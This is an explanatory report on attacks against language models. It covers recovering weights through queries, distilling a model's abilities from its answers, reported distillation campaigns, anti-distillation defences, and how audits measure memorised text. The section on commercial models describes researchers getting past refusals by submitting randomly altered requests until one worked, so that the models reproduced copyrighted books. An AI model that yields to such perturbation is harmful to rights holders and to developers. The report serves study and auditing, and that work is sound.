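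Carlini and others presented a polynomial-time version of the attack in 2025, but Ito, Miura and Todo disputed this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). Some units in trained networks are active for almost every input and so cause almost no bends. The number of queries needed to find the rare inputs that switch them off can grow exponentially with depth. The attacker can ignore units that are always off, but a unit that is always on affects every later layer, and leaving it out stops the attack. Ito and colleagues instead recover the unit's effect from bends in the next layer. The recovered network may have different weights from the original, but it gives the same outputs as long as the unit stays on.

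The same team extracted complete trained networks using only labels in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units, or about 14,000 weights for MNIST-sized inputs. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 percent of 100,000 random-noise inputs, which doesn't directly measure agreement on pictures of digits. The main advance was a way to find each unit's sign from about 50 previously collected bends, with no further queries. On a larger network with five hidden layers of 128 units, it identified 506 of 510 signs correctly, not counting units that were always on or always off.

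All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any real numbers as input, and that the model computes with high precision.

### Feed-forward parts of transformers

Most current language models use smooth functions such as SiLU or GELU instead of ReLU, so there are no sudden changes of slope to find. The 2026 attacks on transformer parts instead measure curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Shi and Fu estimate it from four nearby queries for each pair of input coordinates. Each hidden unit contributes a recognisable pattern to the curvature that reveals the direction of its row in W_g.

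To find the remaining quantities, they compare the outputs at x and −x. SiLU can be written as

silu(z) = z/2 + (z/2) · tanh(z/2)

When z changes sign, z/2 does too, but the other term stays the same. So half the difference between the two outputs doesn't depend on the sign of a unit's gate weights, while half their sum depends on it linearly. The attack uses the difference to fit the size of each gate row and the other two matrices, then uses the sum to find the signs.

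For one block of Qwen3-0.6B, the initial measurements took 9,437,184 queries (64 starting points × 192² coordinate pairs × 4). They covered only 192 of the 1,024 inputs and 128 of the 1,024 outputs. Extending the recovery to all inputs raised the total to about 17.5 million queries, and refinement raised it to 28.5 million for some layers. The median error of the recovered block's output was below 0.001 percent when the researchers ran the target in 64-bit arithmetic. When they ran it in BF16, which deployed models often use, the median error was 4.6 percent, and only 2.2 percent of the recovered weights were exactly right.

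Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, studied an older design with two matrices and no gate. They attacked small image-classifying transformers with 64 inputs to each feed-forward part. Using 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the first matrix's rows with an average cosine similarity above 0.91 (1 is a perfect match). They then fitted the remaining weights with additional queries and put the copy back into the classifier, which gave the same answer as the original on more than 92 percent of images.

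The attack needs 2d² + 1 queries around one starting point, where d is the number of inputs, so 4,096 inputs would require about 34 million. Rounding the outputs or adding noise disrupted the attack at first, because curvature estimates divide by the square of the distance between queries, which magnifies small errors. Moving the queries further apart restored the average similarity to about 0.91.

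Both teams assume that the attacker can feed any vector directly into the chosen part and read the full output vector. Ordinary customers cannot do this, but some white-box tests come close by replacing an activation with chosen values and observing the effect. If the interface returns x + f(x) instead of f(x), the attacker can subtract the known x. Normalisation could be a greater obstacle. Shi and Fu use very small and very large inputs to separate some of the weights, and a normalisation step between the inserted values and the feed-forward part would remove those differences in size.

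### Attention layers

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes a weighted average over the tokens. The weights depend on how well each token matches the last token. An observer who sees only the combined result has to work out what each head contributed.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, solve this with repeated tokens. They submit one altered token followed by m copies of another. As m grows, the altered token's share of each head's average shrinks, but at a different rate for each head. After subtracting the result for a single unaltered token, the output is

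R(m) = Σ_h c_h · r_h / (m + r_h)

where r_h describes how strongly head h attends to the altered token and c_h describes the effect of that token on the output. For H heads, the values at m = 1 to 2H determine every r_h and c_h. Repeating this with other tokens, and with sums of tokens to match up the heads, recovers the whole layer in 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, where d is the length of a token's vector. With 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that would be about 2.1 billion queries.

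The proof assumes exact outputs and token vectors with arbitrary real values, and its attention formula has no term for token position. The method recovers only the combined matrices that affect the output. For instance, each head normally multiplies two matrices to compare tokens, and queries can determine their product but not the separate matrices. Small errors in the outputs can also cause large errors in the recovered weights, and Kim and Kim show that this magnification has no general limit when heads can be arbitrarily similar. They extend the method to a transformer with one attention layer and a ReLU feed-forward part, which is still far simpler than a deep language model.

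### Learning an equivalent model without its weights

Someone who only wants a model that behaves the same may not need to recover any layer. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built a table with a row for each opening text and a column for each combination of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the opening and the continuation. The last layer limits the rank of a table of single next-token predictions, but not of this larger table. They still found that low-rank tables approximated it well in a wide range of open models, which may make a model's behavior easier to copy.

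Because of this pattern, the model's response to one prompt is roughly a weighted combination of its responses to others. The researchers used this to continue a prompt without submitting it to the model, an open one called OLMo-1b. They queried it only with unrelated nonsense and combined the logits. The resulting text was coherent, and the combined predictions were closer to the model's real ones than those of earlier versions saved during training.

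The team's follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), proves that an algorithm can learn such a model efficiently if it can request all the next-token log-probabilities for any text. The algorithm selects a set of opening texts whose rows can be combined to approximate the others, then tests the resulting predictions on continuations drawn from the model. When a prediction fails, it adds the continuation that exposed the error and starts again. Each failure reveals a new direction in a space of limited dimension, so the number of failures is limited too. The algorithm needs to choose its queries because even rank-two models can encode problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn from random samples.

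Low-rank approximations of real models are not yet accurate enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem assumes that the error falls quickly as the rank d grows, like 1/d^C for some large constant C. In OLMo2-1b, the measured error fell like 1/d^0.1, so halving it would take a rank about 1,000 times as high. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn from TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. Its output was readable but odd. For example, it described a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

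The algorithm produces a procedure for generating text from stored logits, so even a perfect result would contain none of the target's original weights or layers. It would reveal little about the developer's design and give an auditor no activations to examine, but it would reproduce what the model can do. For the developer, this would be more like having the model distilled than having its weights stolen.

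### From single layers to a whole production model

None of these methods extracts a complete production language model through its ordinary interface. The 1.2-million-weight network from 2024 was less than one five-thousandth the size of the smallest LLaMA model. The newer attacks target parts of a transformer, and Shi and Fu describe working out a block's responses from the final output as an unsolved problem. Even with direct access to one block, their 28.5 million queries would take about 33 days at a tenth of a second each.

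Four obstacles protect a model from someone who sees only its outputs. The attacks need inputs that differ by tiny amounts, but a customer can only choose whole tokens. Attackers have to recover layers in order, so depth makes every later step harder. Low-precision arithmetic hides small differences between outputs. Errors from earlier layers also carry over into later ones. Biswas and colleagues prove, under certain conditions, that the angle θ between a unit's estimated and true weights satisfies

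sin θ ≤ 2ε / δ

where ε combines the errors from earlier layers and from the current measurements, and δ measures how firmly exact data would determine the weights. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the estimate could be off by almost 12 degrees.

Most of these obstacles disappear for an auditor who sees the inputs and outputs of every matrix. Ordinary text produces varied activations, so this auditor doesn't need to make tiny changes to the input. Depth no longer matters much, because the auditor can solve for each matrix separately from its own measured values, and an error in one layer does not affect the next. Limited precision remains a problem, especially in directions where the activations vary little. But the auditor doesn't have to compare almost identical queries, which would magnify rounding errors, and extra input-output pairs can average some of those errors out. The papers discussed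 here did not test this on a large language model, so it is uncertain how accurate the recovered weights would be.

A model keeps more of its protection when auditors can see only some of its activations. Biswas and colleagues used gradients, hidden activations and true weights from earlier layers in parts of their attack, yet their copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56 and 58 percent of test images. They did not use the activations to solve each layer as a set of linear equations, so this result doesn't show that full activation access is safe. An auditor who sees only the values between blocks avoids accumulating errors from one block to the next, but still has to separate attention from the feed-forward part within each block.

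Limiting the amount of data returned is more reliable than limiting the number of queries. A layer with m outputs and n inputs has m × n weights, and solving for them takes n input-output pairs, each with m output numbers. The auditor therefore has to receive at least as many numbers as there are weights. A few thousand tokens could supply enough numbers for every layer of a small model, but only if the interface returned the complete activations for each token.

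## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

An interface that returns few numbers can protect a model's weights but does much less to protect its abilities, because distillation works with plain text alone. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. The student keeps its own architecture and starts from its own weights, so its owner learns nothing about the teacher's design. The student is also less useful than a stolen copy of the teacher's weights, because it mainly learns the skills that the prompts required, and a small student can rarely match everything a large teacher does.

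### How distillation works

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six distillation methods under the same conditions. The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the student Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both open models from Meta. In the main comparison, each method could use up to 1,000 queries.

The first step in copying a model is choosing prompts. Four of the methods took theirs from a pool of 100,000, with 80 percent from real conversations with chatbots and the rest from public question sets. A method called Model Leeching put questions from this pool into templates. Another, QEDKS, expanded three questions into 498 templated queries and 499 follow-up questions.

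The attacker then collects the teacher's answers and trains the student on them. In the simplest method, SeqKD, training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer more likely. For a prompt x and an answer with the tokens y_1 to y_n, it minimises

L = −Σ_t log P_student(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

A token the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this sum, and one it gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. More elaborate methods also let the student write its own answers. One of them, SODA, then trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.

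Finally, the attacker tests the student on tasks that did not appear in training. Liu and colleagues used six public test sets on science, mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They also measured how closely the student's wording resembled the teacher's on 3,000 other prompts. The two measures ranked the methods differently. QEDKS produced the closest wording but came fourth in accuracy. Model Leeching, which kept only the answer text from each reply, produced the least similar wording, but its accuracy of 61.05 percent was close to the best result of 61.12 percent.

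These accuracies don't show how much ability the students gained, because the comparison omits their scores before training. With SeqKD, accuracy was 60.7 percent after 100 queries and 60.5 percent after 10,000. The student was already a capable model, so it probably had most of this accuracy before training. A clearer test would use a teacher with a skill the student lacks.

### Teaching a student school mathematics

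Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, created such a teacher from the small model Qwen3-0.6B. They trained it on 7,473 school mathematics problems with worked solutions from a collection called GSM8K. On 500 test problems, the teacher scored 44.6 percent and the base model from which it came scored 4.0 percent. Each student started from the same base model, and the researchers calculated how much of the gap it regained:

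share regained = (student − base) / (teacher − base)

A student that scored 43.0 percent, for example, regained 39.0 of the 40.6 points, or 96 percent. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| What the student learned from | Prompts | Test score | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Wikipedia text | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top-k scores | School mathematics | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full logits | Wikipedia text | 10.2% | 15.3% |
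| Top-k scores | Wikipedia text | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Full logits | School mathematics | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| Written answers | School mathematics | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| Written answers and logits | Both | 45.7% | 102.6% |

The last two students were about as good as the teacher. With 500 test problems, chance alone makes each score uncertain by about two points, so the last student's 102.6 percent does not mean it surpassed the teacher.

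The 96 percent result required only 2,000 written answers. If each had 256 tokens, they held at most about one megabyte of information in total, while the teacher's weights fill about 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. This was enough because the student already had the rest of the model, including its knowledge of language. The volume of returned data limits how much of the weights can be recovered, but it is therefore a poor guide to whether abilities can be copied.

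### Why matching probabilities did not transfer the skill

The students that learned from logits came very close to the teacher by one measure. Nie and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

KL = Σ_i P_teacher(i) · log(P_teacher(i) / P_student(i))

A student trained on the logits for mathematics prompts had 99 percent less divergence than a student trained without a teacher. A student trained on the top-k scores for the same prompts had 98 percent less divergence, but it regained only 12 percent of the skill.

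One reason is that the students were trained to match the teacher's predictions along the text of each question, but not on solutions written by the teacher. For the question "A box holds 12 eggs. How many eggs do 3 boxes hold?", these predictions concern how the question will continue. A student has to learn to produce the calculation 3 × 12 = 36, which comes in the solution.

The divergence is also an average over many tokens, most of which have little to do with mathematics. Nie and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia text, so a low value shows mainly that the two models make similar predictions on encyclopaedia articles. Even if it were measured on solutions to mathematics problems, a student could match nearly every token and still fail by choosing the wrong number at one step, because later steps build on the error.

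Conversely, the student trained on top-k scores for Wikipedia text regained 28 percent of the skill, even though it ended up 14 percent further from the teacher than the student trained without one. In a related test, the same training method agreed with the teacher's most likely token 81 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a method that matched the whole distribution better. This may explain the result, because the mathematics test always took the most likely token, so errors in the rest of the distribution didn't affect the score.

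The low figures for top-k scores and logits offer little reassurance about auditors, because they apply to someone who submits fixed texts and sees only the scores for those texts. Nie and colleagues point out that anyone who can pick a token from the scores, add it to the prompt and query again will obtain the teacher's written answer. An auditor who sees scores for every token of a reply also has the reply. The paper's theorem on how much top-k scores leave undetermined covers single predictions, so it does not limit what can be copied through repeated queries.

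### How far a test on a small model generalises

The experiment was close to the easiest case for an attacker because the teacher and student had the same architecture and starting weights. Nie and colleagues expect less success when these differ. In a check with a teacher of 1.7 billion weights and a student of 0.6 billion, training on full logits removed only 8 percent of the divergence, and training on top-k scores removed none. Nie and colleagues did not measure how much ability the students in this check acquired.

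The teacher's skill was also narrow and recently learned, from a few thousand examples. A leading model's abilities come from far more training, and 2,000 answers are unlikely to pass them on. Some of the gap may also have come from the answer format. The test scored either a number after a special marker or the last number in a reply of up to 256 tokens. A base model that found the right answer but kept writing could therefore be marked wrong, and learning when to stop would count as regained skill.

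The advantage of one kind of access over another also varied with the task. When Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with short programming problems, top-k scores closed 46 percent of the gap, full logits 44 percent and written answers 100 percent. The advantage of written answers is the result most likely to hold for larger models. As further evidence, Nie and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other models gained its abilities from its written reasoning, without access to its logits.

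### Campaigns that developers have reported

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detailed accusations of large-scale copying. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid others from doing this to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt with its reply. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reported on a June letter to US senators in which Anthropic accused Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made further accusations in September, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reported its figures. All the numbers below are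 Anthropic's claims.

| Claim made | Company | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | (same total) | Not stated |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | (same total) | Not stated |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 25,000 | April to June 2026 |
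| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | May to July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | May to July 2026 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Not stated | 14 days in July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | June to July 2026 |

The two claims about Alibaba cover overlapping periods, but the later one involves five times as many exchanges and about a seventh as many accounts. They may be about different operations.

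OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee in February. According to Just Security, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) quotes OpenAI as accusing DeepSeek and others of trying to "free-ride" on its investments. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that in September, US agencies including the FBI and the NSA accused six named Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024.

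DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba had not answered a June request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely adopted technique and said the accusations were meant to curb China's technological progress. He was not speaking for Alibaba, and Anthropic's September report later accused SenseTime as well.

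Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Outsiders would need its account records to check this. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it sells the models and cites the campaigns to support controls on chip exports to China. Even if the counts are right, they do not show how much the accused companies' models gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

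### How many answers an audit collects

The six test sets that Liu and colleagues used contain 28,659 questions. An auditor who asked each question ten times would collect about 287,000 answers. That is more than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, but only about a five-hundredth of the number it attributed to Alibaba in September. That campaign reportedly peaked at almost three million exchanges a day, a rate that would produce 287,000 answers in a little over two hours.

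Totals also depend on what counts as an answer. Many of these questions are multiple-choice, so an answer can be a single letter, but a model working as an agent may exchange dozens of messages with its tools on one task. An audit with 500 such tasks, ten attempts at each and 50 exchanges per attempt would produce 250,000 exchanges, most of them far more informative than a letter.

An audit that uses ordinary questions is therefore unlikely to replace a large campaign. But the mathematics experiment needed only 2,000 answers, and some material is valuable even in small amounts.

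Visible reasoning is the clearest example, because it gives a student model steps to imitate, whereas a reply of "36" gives it only the result. According to Infobae, Alibaba sought such steps by adding a fixed instruction to every request so that Claude would write out its reasoning before the final answer. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. An auditor with access to a model's raw chain of thought receives this reasoning directly.

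An attacker can also copy a model's grading ability from relatively few answers. In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked large models to rate other models' replies from 1 to 10, with budgets of roughly 300 to 2,000 queries. Their method turns the scores into comparisons without further queries. If the teacher has scored ten replies to one question, an attacker can form 45 pairs and work out which reply the teacher would prefer in each. The method also selects new replies on which the student is uncertain. In one test, a student with 1.7 billion weights gave the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only 38 percent of the time, but agreed with it on the better of two replies 77 percent of the time. Developers use such judgments as rewards in training, and Anthropic listed grading among the tasks that DeepSeek requested. An auditor who uses a developer's model as a grader collects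 the same kind of data, even if the model returns only numbers.

Prompts written by experts are valuable to distillers, separately from the model's answers. Anthropic says that some distillers want tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. An audit's difficult tasks and scoring rules would suit this purpose. The auditor often owns them, so a leak could harm both the auditor and the model's developer.

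A single answer on a dangerous subject, such as correct instructions for a weapon, can be harmful even if no one trains a model on it. Training a student model on answers from a version of the model that never refuses could also teach the student to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards, but gives no measurements to support this.

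Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An auditor who tests a model before release has answers that competitors cannot yet buy. Much of this advantage disappears on the day of release, so a developer could reasonably ask for stricter rules on storing the answers until then.

### Defences that alter the answers

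Liu and colleagues also tested ten defences against distillation. Three look for suspicious patterns in incoming queries and leave the answers unchanged. Another, DuFFin, examines a finished model for signs that it came from the teacher. The other six change the answers.

Three of these six try to make the answers less useful for training. ADS changes which tokens the teacher chooses, using gradients from a stand-in student to find text that would teach it badly. DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer for the same purpose. Trace Rewriting has a model rewrite each complete answer before release. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Qwen2.5-7B students trained on 1,000 answers from a much larger teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

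| Distillation method | Unaltered answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| SODA | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |

None of the three defences came close to preventing distillation. Training on the altered answers lowered the student's score by at most 3.5 points, and in two cases raised it slightly. The comparison has no estimate of chance variation, so differences of half a point mean little.

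The remaining three, ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity, hide a statistical pattern in the answers. A student might inherit the pattern, which would reveal where its training text came from. In Radioactivity, a secret key and the preceding tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary at each position, and the software adds 2 to the logits of those tokens. This multiplies their odds by about 7.4, which would raise a combined probability of 25 percent to about 71 percent. The developer can later check whether a suspected student favours the same tokens.

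Liu and colleagues found that the patterns rarely survived training. ADFP's detector found no signal in two of three students and almost none in the third. GINSEW's scores were tiny, and for one student the score was lower with the pattern than without it. Radioactivity's detector computes a p-value, the probability that so strong a pattern would arise by chance. The p-value was about 0.00000003 for the QEDKS student and almost exactly the same for a student trained on unaltered answers, so a developer who relied on this test could accuse the wrong company. DuFFin ranked a distilled student above an unrelated model in only 2 of 12 comparisons.

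An attacker can also rewrite the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tested this on the three hidden patterns, using a paraphrasing model and translation into French and back. Before rewriting, only Radioactivity showed any sign of being inherited, and the sign was weak, with a p-value of 0.31 compared with 0.90 for answers without the pattern. Paraphrasing raised the p-value to 0.53 and back-translation raised it to 0.80. Because none of the patterns had left a strong trace, the test provides little evidence about whether a strong one would survive.

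Rewriting the answers also reduced the accuracy of the attacker's student model. With Radioactivity, accuracy fell from 58.1 percent to 56.1 after paraphrasing and to 48.6 after back-translation, a larger drop than any of the defences caused. Liu and colleagues did not rewrite answers protected by ADS, DOGe or Trace Rewriting, so their results do not show whether those defences would survive rewriting.

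### What altered answers would do to an audit

The benchmark measured how the defences affected student models, but not how they affected audits. An auditor wants to know what a particular model does, but altered answers show what the model and the defence do together. The test results still describe the product on sale if customers receive the same altered answers, but not if the developer alters only the auditor's.

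Tests for dangerous abilities need to measure the most a model can do, so even a small loss of accuracy can mislead. Suppose an auditor uses 1,000 questions and treats a score of 60 percent as a warning sign. A model that would score 62 percent might score 59 with a defence in place and appear safe. Asking more questions would reduce the chance variation in such a test, which is about 1.5 points, but not the three-point loss from the defence.

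A hidden pattern can also distort tests for rare behaviour. Suppose a harmful reply begins with a particular word, which the model produces 0.1 percent of the time. That figure rises to about 0.7 percent if Radioactivity selects the word but none of its competitors, and falls to about 0.01 percent if it selects the competitors instead. Averaging over repetitions of the same prompt does not correct the distortion, because the selection depends on the key and the preceding tokens, which stay the same. Varying the wording of the prompt would help.

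Trace Rewriting is the least suitable defence for an audit, because an auditor looking for signs of deception in a model's reasoning would be reading a rewritten version, and the rewriting might have removed those signs.

A developer could avoid these problems by switching the defences off for the auditor and relying on confidentiality and secure storage instead. If it keeps them on, it could let the auditor run a sample of prompts with and without them to measure the difference. The defences did little to hinder distillation in the benchmark, so there is not much reason to accept the distortion they cause in an audit.

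## Training text and hidden prompts that come out in answers

Language models reproduce some passages of their training text exactly, including parts of emails and copyrighted books. A publisher may ask an auditor whether a model can substitute for its books, and a regulator may ask whether it reveals personal data. Memorised test answers also make a model look more capable than it is. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, after finding that leading models reproduced the reference solutions almost word for word.

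### Measuring memorisation

The usual test takes 100 tokens from a document in the training data. The auditor submits the first 50 and checks whether the model continues with the other 50, which make about 37 words. In the simplest version, the software always picks the most likely next token, which is called greedy decoding, so the auditor needs only one try. The passage counts as extracted if the continuation matches exactly.

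Greedy decoding can overstate or understate how often ordinary sampling would reproduce a passage. If the correct token is the most likely one at all 50 positions, but has a probability of only 0.6 each time, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, while sampling would do so about 8 times in a trillion tries. If 49 tokens are certain and the other ranks second with a probability of 0.4, greedy decoding never reproduces the passage, but sampling does so in 40 percent of tries.

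Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate the probability q that one try produces the whole continuation y_1 to y_50:

q = P(y_1) × P(y_2) × … × P(y_50) = exp(Σ_t log P(y_t))

Each factor is the probability of the correct token given all the text before it. If every factor is 0.9, q is about 0.005. The chance that the passage appears at least once in n tries is

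1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model has probability q of producing a passage on each independent try, the probability that it produces the passage at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The passage is extractable with probability p within n tries if this value is at least p. For q = 0.001 and 1,000 tries, the value is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Reaching 99 percent takes about 4,600 tries.

This test takes far fewer queries with log-probabilities. An auditor who sees only text would need thousands of samples to estimate a q of 0.001. If the interface returns log-probabilities for every token of a submitted text, the auditor can submit the passage once and add up its 50 log-probabilities, without the model having to generate the passage. If the interface shows only the top k candidates for the next token, the auditor needs 50 queries, one per position, and the calculation fails wherever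 the correct token falls outside the top k.

Searching a model's output for exact copies of training text misses a copy that differs by one comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) presents an efficient way to calculate a lower limit on the chance that a model will output a near-exact copy.

### Telling memorisation from coincidence

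A match does not always prove that the model memorised the text. Models can predict common phrases, and they will repeat a sentence that the prompt contains. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose comparing each passage with similar passages that were not in the training data, such as encyclopaedia entries written later. With N comparison passages, they calculate

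p-value = (1 + number of comparison passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 comparison passages score at least as high as the suspected one, the p-value is 0.005. The result is less reliable the more the comparison passages differ from the suspected one in ways unrelated to training.

Whether a correct continuation is evidence of memorization depends heavily on its length. In a test on Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, produced correct 10-token continuations for unseen passages about 24 percent as often as for passages from its training data. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

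For 50-token passages from books, the comparison put the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a q of 10⁻²⁰ can therefore count as memorised even though sampling it is infeasible in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore use "extractable memorization" only for passages that pass the comparison and that a realistic number of queries would almost certainly produce.

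### Books recovered from open models

Nicholas Carlini and others first showed in 2021 that language models can reproduce training text word for word. In 2023, Milad Nasr and others got ChatGPT to do so with simple, repetitive prompts. Their longest exact match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues later measured how much of particular books models had retained, testing 200 books on 14 open models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated through file sharing and that several developers used for training. The researchers tested a passage starting every 10 characters, or about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*, and counted a passage as extracted if q was at least 0.001.

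Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some almost entirely. Extracted passages covered about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and 43 percent even with a threshold of q = 0.5. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by an author who sued Meta, coverage stayed below 0.4 percent.

An average doesn't show how much memorisation varies between books. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that some earlier estimates put the memorised share of training passages between 0.1 and 10 percent. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen Books3 passages, yet it had memorised all of George Orwell's *1984*.

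The team also generated a nearly complete copy of the Harry Potter book from the opening text "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, and inserted the chapter headings themselves. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

### Books recovered from commercial models

Commercial models have refusals and output filters, and their interfaces give users less control. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of these models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then repeatedly asked for more. Two refused at first, so the researchers submitted many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. The table shows the results for the same Harry Potter book. The costs listed cover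 only the requests for more text.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Requests for more text | Cost | Refused at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 | No |

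The count includes only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so coincidence is a very unlikely explanation. The procedure also failed at the first step, as it should have, for a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. But the settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them by risk. Most experiments recovered 10 percent of the book or less, even though the researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. Newer models have replaced all four, and these figures are weak evidence of how much the newer ones would reproduce.

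Some auditors can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measurement is invalid. The measurement counted any run of five matching words, whereas the usual minimum is about 37. The prompts contained detailed plot summaries, each half as long as the excerpt it described, and the models wrote about 100 times as much text as the book contained. Without a comparison on books the models had never been trained on, nobody can tell how many matches were coincidences.

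The objection does not apply to the longest matches, some over 460 words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model output memorised text it would otherwise withhold, but the 90 percent figure is not reliable. Cooper also co-wrote both of the book studies above, so much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers.

### A measure of extraction risk for interfaces

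Some interfaces let users change the temperature, which controls how evenly probability is spread across tokens, and how many of the most likely tokens the software samples from. A test at one fixed setting may therefore underestimate the risk of extraction. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proposes a measure that covers every setting. An interface satisfies (l, b)-inextractability for a protected collection if extracting any passage of at least l tokens takes at least 2ᵇ queries on average, or about a million when b = 20.

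They calculate b from the rank of each correct token. If a token ranks third, two others are always at least as likely, so no choice of settings can give it a probability above one third. For a passage whose tokens have the ranks r_1 to r_l,

q ≤ 1 / (r_1 × r_2 × … × r_l)

and b is −log₂ of the highest such value in the collection. Suppose 47 tokens of a 50-token passage rank first, two rank second and one ranks fourth. The limit is 1/16, so b is 4 and an ideal attacker needs about 16 queries. A real attacker would need more, because choosing the best setting at each position requires knowing the correct token's rank.

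When an interface returns probabilities for only the top m tokens, the method uses 1/r for tokens inside the top m and the model's ordinary probability for the rest. The ordinary probability is never higher than 1/r, so with a small m the result is a practical estimate and no longer a strict upper limit.

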